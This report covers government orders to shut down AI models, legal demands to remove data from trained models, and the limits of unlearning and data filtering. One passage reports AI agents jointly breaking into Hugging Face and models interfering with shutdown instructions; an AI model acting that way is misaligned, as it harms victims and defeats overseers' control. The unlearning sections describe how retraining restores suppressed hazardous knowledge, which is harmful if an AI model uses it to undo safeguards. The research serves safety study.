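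Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. An agreed scale might have made the argument between officials and Anthropic on 12 June more specific.

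The June order also showed a limit on selective shutdowns. Anthropic could stop serving everyone within hours, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality as their requests arrived. A Canadian on a work visa in Texas may use the same company account as an American colleague, and nothing in their requests distinguishes them. With more time, Anthropic might have been able to collect identity documents, and the arrangement of 26 June worked because it used a list of named institutions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular users, but a company can do that only if it already has information that identifies them.

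### Which copies an order reaches

Anthropic controlled the copies of Fable 5 on its own service, so an order to the company was enough to stop them. The weights remained intact, which is why Anthropic could restore the model so soon after the government lifted the controls.

A developer needs a cloud company's cooperation to switch off copies of a model that the cloud company runs. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) records a notice that Amazon Web Services (AWS) issued at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. Anthropic had to ask because developers cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon's Bedrock service runs their models, as AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains. Other arrangements give the developer more control. Anthropic's *Claude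 Fable 5.2*, a page about a later model, distinguishes between versions on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and versions that Google manages. The June order was addressed only to Anthropic and worked because Anthropic's cloud partners cooperated, so it would be safer to address such orders to the cloud companies as well.

A developer may have no control over a copy of its model installed on a customer's private systems. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The claim helped Anthropic's case, since the company was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. But the government had a strong reason to contest the claim and did not do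 so when Anthropic's lawyer repeated it at a hearing. The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, although an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. To stop a copy like this, a government has to order the customer to turn it off, because the installed version will keep working even if the developer refuses to supply updates.

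Stolen weights would be the hardest copies to stop, since a thief is unlikely to obey an order and may be in another country. Yet the government's legal authority over them is clearest under export law. Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for export controls because they are the technology itself, whereas it is doubtful that the rules cover someone who merely uses a model over a network. The government could order cloud companies not to run a stolen model, which might help if the model needed more hardware than the thief owned, but the companies would first have to recognise it.

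A shutdown order can do even less about a model that anyone can download, because taking the file down stops only new downloads. Export rules also exempt widely disseminated software. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption to defend its hosted models, and the exemption seems to fit publicly downloadable weights even better.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done on other computers. In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks, broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Ending inference prevents such agents from choosing further steps, but a program they left running on someone else's server could continue. Researchers have also found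 that models sometimes interfere with instructions to shut down, so a provider needs a way to stop a model without its cooperation.

### The cost to services that depend on a model

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed that every day without Fable 5 disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable*, and it told the court that the loss was eroding its viability as a business. Fable 5 had been available for little more than three days before the shutdown, so either Legion had come to depend on it very quickly or it was overstating the damage. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court never had to decide which was true.

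Most customers had a substitute because Anthropic's other models still worked, including Opus 4.8, which was already answering the requests that Fable 5's filters diverted. A shutdown of every model from one provider would be a much harder test. The organisations using Mythos 5 were worse off because they had chosen it for security work that the alternatives did less well. The order was intended to keep a hacking tool from attackers, but it also took the tool from defenders, and according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

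*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. A second supplier is a more practical protection for an individual business, if the business has tested the replacement before it needs it.

Many service agreements compensate customers for short outages and let them leave after very long ones, but an 18-day suspension by government order falls between the two. Spencer Fane also suggests that contracts require prompt notice, lower fees during a suspension, and help with moving to another model. They should also cover what happens when a model returns in a different form. Fable 5 came back with a filter that interrupted ordinary debugging work more often, and a customer might reasonably question whether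 this was still the service it had agreed to buy.

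## Laws that require material to be removed from a trained model

A shutdown order leaves a model's weights intact, but privacy, copyright and content laws sometimes require changes to the model so that it no longer holds or no longer produces a piece of information. A company can delete training data, delete the whole model, remove one item from the model, or stop the model from repeating the item. Legal writing tends to call all of these deletion, though they differ greatly in cost and only some of them change the model.

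### One wrong date of birth

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained in 2024 that ChatGPT gave a false date of birth for him. According to the complaint, he had asked OpenAI to stop this and the company had replied that it was impossible (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not disclose where the date came from. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data.

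If OpenAI had deleted every page containing the false date from its training data, the existing model would still have given that date. The deletion could only have improved models trained later. The false date also might not have been in the training data at all, since a model that has seen little about a person can produce a plausible date from patterns in other people's biographies.

Deleting the model would remove the date, but other users would lose the model too. Deletion might not help Schrems for long, since a replacement trained on similar data could make the same mistake or a new one.

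To remove only the false date, OpenAI would have to try unlearning, or fine-tune the model on the correct date. If this worked, the rest of the model would stay usable, but the false date might return when someone phrased the question differently. Erasure may also be the wrong goal, because Schrems needs the model to give the right date or none, and a model that stops giving one false date can still guess another.

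The quickest remedy is a filter on ChatGPT's answers, but it would protect Schrems only where the filter was running. A crude filter that blocked his name would also suppress accurate information about a public figure.

A later complaint, filed in March 2025 by noyb (2025), the privacy group that Schrems founded, asked for two of these remedies together. noyb acted for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the convicted murderer of two of his sons. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime, though ChatGPT got his home town and number of sons right. noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model until it gave accurate results about him. Deleting the output would erase a saved conversation, whereas fine-tuning would change the model's weights. ChatGPT had meanwhile gained web search and stopped repeating the story, which may have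 ended most of the harm without removing anything from the model. Ireland's data protection authority is now handling the complaint, according to Jansen's *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

### China's three-month deadline

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI, which DigiChina translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 15, a provider that learned of non-compliant output had to filter it and then, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again "through such methods as optimization training", meaning further training of the model. The draft also required generated content to be "true and accurate", so the three-month deadline could have applied to an error as small as a wrong date of birth.

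Article 15 of the draft required only that the output not recur, so providers had some choice of method and could have relied on refusal training alone. But they had to achieve that result, and a single reworded prompt that produced the output again could have put them in breach. The law firm Han Kun (2023) warned in May that providers would find it hard to trace the source of offending content and to retrain a model to prevent it.

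The final rules took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 14, in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, make corrections through "measures such as model optimization training", and report to the authorities. The final rules dropped the three-month deadline and the duty to prevent the content from recurring. They also replaced the demand for true and accurate output with a duty to take effective measures to increase accuracy. In July Han Kun described the final version as more tolerant of immature services.

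With this change, the Chinese authorities in effect conceded that a provider can try to correct a model but cannot reliably promise, by a fixed date, that an output will never return. They still kept retraining as one of the expected measures. Article 11 requires providers to deal promptly with people's requests to delete their personal information, but it does not specify whether that includes information in the model's weights. The draft had also let people ask for "masking", which a provider could have done with a filter.

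### Whether a model contains personal data

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when an organisation has processed the data unlawfully. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression, but none for data that is technically hard to erase. Article 16 adds a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. These rights apply to a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data.

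The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) concludes that language models do not contain personal data, because they handle text as word fragments. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to a person. The regulator accepted that attackers can sometimes extract training data, but argued that this takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal, so it should not count when deciding whether someone is identifiable. On this view, Schrems could require an operator to correct or erase a chatbot's answers, but not to change the model's weights. Unlawful training would also not make it unlawful for another company to use the finished model.

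Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position. It advised in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if no readable record exists. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and that ordinary queries could produce such data, intentionally or not. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, but a model fine-tuned to imitate one person's voice can never count as anonymous.

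The EDPB has the better argument about whether models store personal data. Extracting the data doesn't always take the effort that Hamburg relied on, which included comparing a model's output with its training data. Schrems can check his own date of birth without any training data, and anyone can ask a chatbot about a well-known person without mounting an attack. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. Nolte, Finck and Meding's *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most such models memorise at least a small part of their training data. Hamburg has a stronger point that nobody can adjust chosen parameters without risking damage to the rest of the model, but this matters more for choosing a remedy than for deciding whether the model contains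 the data.

The EDPB left that difficulty to regulators' discretion. If a regulator finds that a company trained a model unlawfully, it may fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. It must choose a proportionate measure, and may consider technical and financial feasibility and whether the company could retrain the model instead. Feasibility can therefore affect what a regulator orders, even though Article 17 has no feasibility clause.

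A developer can also keep running an unlawfully trained model if it makes the model truly anonymous. The EDPB considers that the GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and that the earlier breach does not make running it unlawful. The developer would have to prove that the model is anonymous.

#### Later guidance and proposals

In July 2026 the regulators moved closer to Hamburg's position in practice but kept their own theory. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) acknowledge that with current technology "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model." If a model outputs sensitive information that its developer collected by accident, such as someone's health or political opinions, the draft says the developer should delete the information from its datasets as soon as it is found and immediately stop the output by strengthening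 filters or restricting prompts. In the longer term, the developer should consider unlearning or something equally effective. The public could comment on the draft until 30 October 2026, according to the EDPB's consultation page.

A second draft from the same day treats anonymity as depending on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under that approach, the same model weights could be personal data for a developer who can probe them freely but anonymous for a customer who can reach them only through filters. If the developer then published the weights, many more people could probe them, and the argument that they are anonymous for the customer would be much weaker.

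The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR to account for the difficulty of removing data from a model. Under the text quoted by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), a company that finds sensitive data in its training set or model "shall remove such data" unless removal requires disproportionate effort. In that case, the company would have to protect the data and keep it out of outputs and away from third parties, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. This order of duties is sensible because it gives a company something achievable to do when removal fails. But the proposal would not cover Schrems, since a date of birth is not in the GDPR's sensitive categories. The proposal is part of a wider package of changes to EU digital law, and the part on AI rules moved ahead first, with a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus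 Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

Courts have done little to settle these questions. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, the only such fine counted in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

### California's broader definition

In August 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* reported that Hamburg's paper had intensified an international debate. A month later, California took the opposite position from Hamburg. Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "that are capable of outputting personal information".

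The amendment applied existing rights to AI systems, with their existing limits, and did not create a new right to have a model changed. The right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which leaves out most of what developers gather from the web, and the Act exempts much publicly available information. The right to correction also covers information from other sources, but it requires only commercially reasonable efforts. A Californian in Schrems's position would probably do better to ask for correction rather than deletion.

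The words "capable of outputting" are also open to interpretation. They describe a system, which includes any filters around the model, so a company could argue that a reliable filter takes its system outside the definition. A person with a copy of the weights and no filter could not argue this.

### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy whole models, which avoids the problem of removing one item from a model. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition and kept the pictures of people who had deactivated their accounts. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete those pictures and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled charges that its Kurbo app had collected children's data without proper parental consent.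 It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid settled with the FTC in December 2023 after its facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using such technology for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any models built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

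A company can carry out an order to destroy models without working out what each model learned from each person's data, as long as it knows which models it trained on the data and where the copies are. Destroying the models also removes the commercial benefit of gathering the data unlawfully, which deleting the dataset alone would not do. The loss was tolerable in these cases because the models served narrow purposes. Destroying a general-purpose model over one person's data would be far harder to justify and would probably fail the EDPB's proportionality test.

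The companies agreed to these orders, so the cases did not test whether the FTC could force a company that contested an order to destroy its model. Such an order also does not bind some people who have copies, such as strangers who have downloaded published weights.

### Song lyrics in the weights

The most demanding ruling came in a copyright case. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, and that this was an act of copying separate from showing them to users. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and that users are responsible for the outputs they prompt. The court rejected both arguments. It also found that the exception allowing developers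 to copy works for text and data mining did not cover lyrics a model had memorised. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

The finding about the weights matters more for OpenAI than the one about the answers. A filter can stop ChatGPT from displaying a song's lyrics, but it doesn't remove the copy inside the model. If that copy is also unlawful, OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics, train another model without them, or stop using the current one where the ruling applies.

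The judgment also weakens Hamburg's claim that models keep only abstract patterns, though it does not show that they keep all their training data. Popular lyrics appear in identical form on many websites, so a model is much more likely to memorise them than a private person's date of birth.

Other cases concern only what a system shows its users. Google is contesting a finding that its AI-generated summaries falsely linked two local publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). At the EU's Court of Justice, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar has advised that a chatbot can infringe press publishers' rights by reusing an article's recognisable wording (TrustList, *EU Advocate General says AI chatbot answers can infringe press rights*). A provider can respond to such complaints by changing its answers, without having to prove what remains in the weights.

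| Text | What it assumes | Main qualifier | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft measures | A provider can stop an output recurring within three months | Further training is only one of the permitted methods | Replaced in July 2023 |
| China's final measures | A provider can stop an output promptly and correct the model | No deadline for the correction and no guarantee against recurrence | In force since August 2023 |
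| GDPR Article 17, as read in Opinion 28/2024 | Regulators can tell whether a model holds personal data, and companies can erase it | Regulators weigh proportionality and feasibility | Article in force; opinion adopted in December 2024 |
| Hamburg's paper | Weights hold no personal data, so correcting inputs and outputs is enough | Training must still be lawful | Discussion paper, at odds with the EDPB |
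| EDPB's draft scraping guidelines | Filters can stop sensitive output now, and unlearning may become possible | Measures must match the state of the art | Consultation ended in October 2026 |
| Proposed GDPR amendment | A company can find and remove sensitive data in a model | Protection instead of removal where the effort is disproportionate | Commission proposal |
| California's AB 1008 | An AI system can be a form of personal information | The system must be capable of outputting the information | In force since January 2025 |
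| FTC orders | A company can identify and destroy the models it built on the data | Bind only the companies that settled | Settlements of 2021, 2022 and 2023 |
| GEMA v OpenAI | A developer can stop keeping lyrics in its weights | Concerns nine songs | First-instance judgment of November 2025, open to appeal when issued |

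## How far training can remove or leave out an ability

A developer that must remove knowledge or a skill from a model can try unlearning on the finished model or train a new one on filtered data. Unlearning is much cheaper, but in experiments it mostly hides knowledge, and a little further training restores it. Data filtering has worked much better for narrow scientific knowledge, but the most detailed published tests used models far smaller than the leading ones. For a broad skill such as hacking, the best-documented large example is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, where the effect was modest.

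### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on dangerous viruses. The retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as general encyclopaedia articles. Software then fine-tunes the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L_retain − λ · L_forget

L_retain is the model's average prediction error on the retain set, and L_forget is its average error on the forget set. Because of the minus sign, a larger error on the forget set counts as an improvement, the reverse of ordinary training. The developer chooses λ (lambda), a positive number that sets how much forgetting matters. If λ is 0.1, a rise of 1 in the forget error offsets a rise of 0.1 in the retain error. A higher λ makes the model forget more but also damages its other abilities more.

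Researchers call this method gradient difference, or gradient ascent if they leave out the retain set. Prediction error has no upper limit, so training for too long can make the model produce nonsense on every subject. A later variant, negative preference optimisation (NPO), scales down the forget-set updates as the model gets worse on that set.

The formula measures only how badly the model predicts the forbidden text, not whether the knowledge is still in the weights. A small change that stops the model from using the knowledge can raise the forget error as much as removing it would, and training tends to produce small changes first.

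Other methods work on the model's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced the best known of these, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). In simplified form, it minimises:

‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that a chosen layer produces for a text x, and h₀(x) is the list it produced before unlearning. The text x_f comes from the forget set, and x_r comes from the retain set. The symbol u is a fixed list of random numbers, c sets its size, and α sets how strongly the method protects other knowledge. The part before the plus sign replaces the layer's normal response to forbidden text with random numbers, so later layers receive little usable information. The part after it keeps the response to other text as it was. Circuit breaking, a related method,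 instead pushes the internal activity on forbidden text in a direction unrelated to the original one.

RMU disturbs the layer regardless of which features of the text the layer is responding to. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies this as a weakness when dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap, because the disturbance affects both.

The same 2024 paper introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which most later work uses to measure the result. Its multiple-choice questions, on subjects including biology and cybersecurity, are proxies because they cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need without being dangerous themselves. Each biology question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should score about 25%. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always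 picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They had to discard the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. A regulator that set a maximum WMDP score would need to discard those questions too, or it might mistake good guessing for dangerous knowledge.

### How retraining tells hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

A benchmark score of 25% after unlearning doesn't show whether a model has lost the facts or still holds them but no longer uses them.

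*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) precisely defines what it means for unlearning to remove a fact. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and a developer had trained a model on that history and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model trained on the real history and put through the same unlearning. The paper writes this as I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the true answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

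Deeb and Roger designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights. They collected facts that the model knew and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They made the model unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and then asked about the remaining fifth. Since the fine-tuning facts would not help the model guess the withheld ones, a higher score on the withheld facts would mean the answers were still in its weights.

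They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, retraining it on 628 facts and withholding 157. For unlearning, they tried gradient difference, RMU and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the withheld facts by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. For facts that the model had learned in pre-training, this ratio was at least 88% for every method, provided that unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. In one experiment they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years.

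The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had added to the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods removed these fairly well, with recovery below 35%. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that unlearning looks better in studies that add facts and then remove them than it would in practice. It may also matter for erasure law, because a company that fine-tuned a model on its customers' records might have a better chance of removing them than a developer has of removing a person's details from pre-training.

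The test can prove that knowledge is hidden, but not that it is gone. If a method hid every fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise says that a low benchmark score straight after unlearning can reflect suppression rather than lasting removal.

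Hidden knowledge can also return without access to the forbidden material. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model unlearned with RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous abilities. Another intervention brought the biology score back to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, without changing the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on harmless tasks can undo unlearning by accident. A business that adapted an unlearned model to answer customers' emails could therefore restore the forbidden knowledge without intending to or noticing.

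Researchers responded by testing models by altering them as well as questioning them. In 2025 Che and colleagues compared safeguards this way and, as O'Brien and colleagues report, found circuit breaking the most resistant to tampering. Several groups, including Che's, have argued that a model that withstands many kinds of tampering probably lacks the ability altogether. This reasoning is also useful for hosted models. Users usually cannot alter the weights of these models freely, but the developer can, so it could use retraining tests to support a claim that it had removed an ability.

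Cooper and colleagues argued in 2024 that unlearning methods do not do what policymakers expect of them. Hiding knowledge without removing it may satisfy a law that covers only a model's answers, but not a ruling like the one on song lyrics, in which a Munich court treated the stored copy as a violation. It is also a poor reason to consider a model's weights safe to release, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model to bring the knowledge back.

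### Results from newer methods

Much of the work since then has tried to make unlearning survive retraining. One explanation for why it does not, described in the survey on cyber defence, is that NPO leaves the weights where a small change can quickly restore the old answers. The proposed remedy is to find, at each training step, the small change δ to the weights w that would undo the most unlearning, then adjust w so that even this change undoes little. In symbols, it minimises over w the largest value of L(w + δ) for any small δ, where L is the unlearning objective.

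According to the survey, this version of NPO matched an earlier method, TAR, with far less computation. But matching TAR is a low standard. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use it because previous studies had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

Two papers from November 2026 show how much reported success at removing an ability depends on the method and the test. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that originally scored 64.8% on the WMDP biology questions. Gradient ascent cut the score to 38.9%, but 25 steps of retraining (rounds of adjusting the weights) raised it to 61.0%, and 100 steps raised it to 64.5%. With the paper's own method, the score after 100 steps was 58.4%. The paper describes the ability as substantially suppressed, but this score was only about six points below the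 original.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a stronger result on another open-weight model, Zephyr-7B. After NPO, the model answered about 26% of the biology questions correctly, which is close to guessing. Retraining on 60 examples raised this to 63%. When the researchers added their own method to NPO, the same retraining raised it only to 36%. This is one of the best results so far for unlearning in a finished model, but an attacker would probably use more than 60 examples.

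*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several better-known methods against a larger retraining effort. The researchers retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about a thousand WMDP questions and tested it on 255 others. None of the methods prevented the model from relearning once the researchers tried enough training settings. The comparison did not include the method tested on Zephyr-7B because it came out later.

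Distillation discards the old weights. A developer first makes a model unlearn something, then trains a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. Because the new model learns only from those outputs, it is unlikely to pick up knowledge that the old model holds but never shows. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues (2025) used this method to match a model trained only on harmless data. Lee's models had at most 500 million weights, and the retraining tests stopped at 500 steps. Distillation also loses much of unlearning's cost advantage, because the developer has to train a second model.

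### Leaving the material out of training

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of data filtering. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

The screening had two stages. Another language model listed technical terms from 24,453 biology documents, and a program searched every training document for those terms. About 91.6% of the pre-training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further checks. In the gentler version, a small classifier then checked whether each remaining document was about the forbidden subject. The stricter version removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in pre-training and 9.4% in the final stage of training. Screening used less than 1% of the computing power that training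 required.

The resulting models did about as well as guessing when they had to judge each answer option separately. Their scores in other subjects did not drop. Models trained with circuit breaking scored similarly on these simple tests, so the advantage of filtering appeared only when the researchers began to retrain the models.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million word fragments, and the filtered models still resisted. They report more than ten times the resistance of the best methods that developers apply after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid circuit breaking. This contrast is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, because unrelated text can restore suppressed facts but cannot teach facts that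 a model never learned.

Even so, 10,000 steps is not a large barrier. Each of these retraining runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle, and note that WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its data and questions. That obstacle would be much smaller for a subject with a large public literature.

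They also tried to improve on filtering by teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the documents with errors and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This did not help, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions, perhaps because the false documents still made the models more familiar with the subject.

#### Removing words instead of documents

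Dropping whole documents from the training data discards harmless text and leaves short dangerous passages in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens (words or word fragments). Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so as a stand-in they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

A classifier labelled each token as medical or not based on the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can refer to a disease or to malicious software. During training, the software either ignored the model's errors on medical tokens or replaced those tokens with a blank marker. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

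In the largest model, replacing the tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. The model's scores on two medical exams fell to around chance. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many weights as the largest model in the study.

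Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU by measuring how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed about one-thirteenth as much text as the model trained with blanked-out tokens. But larger models of both kinds caught up after proportionally less retraining, so a result from a small model may overstate how well filtering would protect a large one.

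Developers could still teach the model to decline medical questions even though it knew little about medicine. After refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained without whole medical documents did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

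Data filtering controls what a model remembers, but a user can still supply information in the prompt, and a model with web search can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did badly from memory but did well when the prompt included the abstract that contained the answer, because they could still read and reason.

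Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little if it only repeats a document that a person could find and read. It adds more if it can combine many documents, explain them and plan the next step, and filtering does not remove those general abilities.

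For a hosted model, the same limitation can be useful. A provider could train a model without dual-use biology (biology with both harmful and legitimate uses) and connect it to a library on the subject only for vetted users. A vetted vaccine researcher would then get full answers, while an anonymous user would not. This depends on controlling access to the library, and would not restrain someone who had the documents and ran a downloaded copy of the model.

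### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, its open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. During training, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. As Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

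Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, the released version on 81%, and the earlier Kimi K3 on 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

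The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. K3 was already fairly capable. NIST, the US standards agency, gave it 32% on a separate hacking test and ranked it above GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June 2026.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing what freely available models could do, and by its own figures it succeeded. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% on the same test, but would have scored above it without the cuts. Kimi K3.1 Pro could therefore comply with a law that forbade developers to release open models more dangerous than existing ones, but not with a law that required them to remove hacking ability, because it still broke into four programs out of five.

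The case does not show what full data filtering would achieve. Moonshot started from a pre-trained model that could already exploit some flaws, and it cut material only in the later stages of training. O'Brien's models were not trained on the forbidden documents at any stage. If Moonshot had also screened its pre-training data, the score might have fallen further, but the model might also have become worse at programming.

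Moonshot's comparison is still unusually informative because it isolates the effect of the cuts. The 81% score alone would have looked like a large increase in danger over Kimi K3, and readers could not have told whether the company had tried to limit it. Normally only a developer can make such a comparison, because outsiders do not have the version trained without the cuts.

### Why skills are harder to remove than facts

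A narrow fact often comes from a few documents, so a developer that removes all of them has probably removed the fact, and most other subjects do not depend on it. Hacking, however, draws on many of the skills that make a model good at software, such as reading unfamiliar code, understanding how memory works, predicting what a program will do with unexpected input, and trying again after an error. A model learns these skills from millions of ordinary programming documents that nobody would label as dangerous.

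A capable model can also use its general abilities to rebuild specialised knowledge. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code and a hint, much as O'Brien's test gave a model the relevant abstract. Someone who wants to attack a particular program can often supply the same material, and a model that reasons well about code then needs few memorised facts about attacks.

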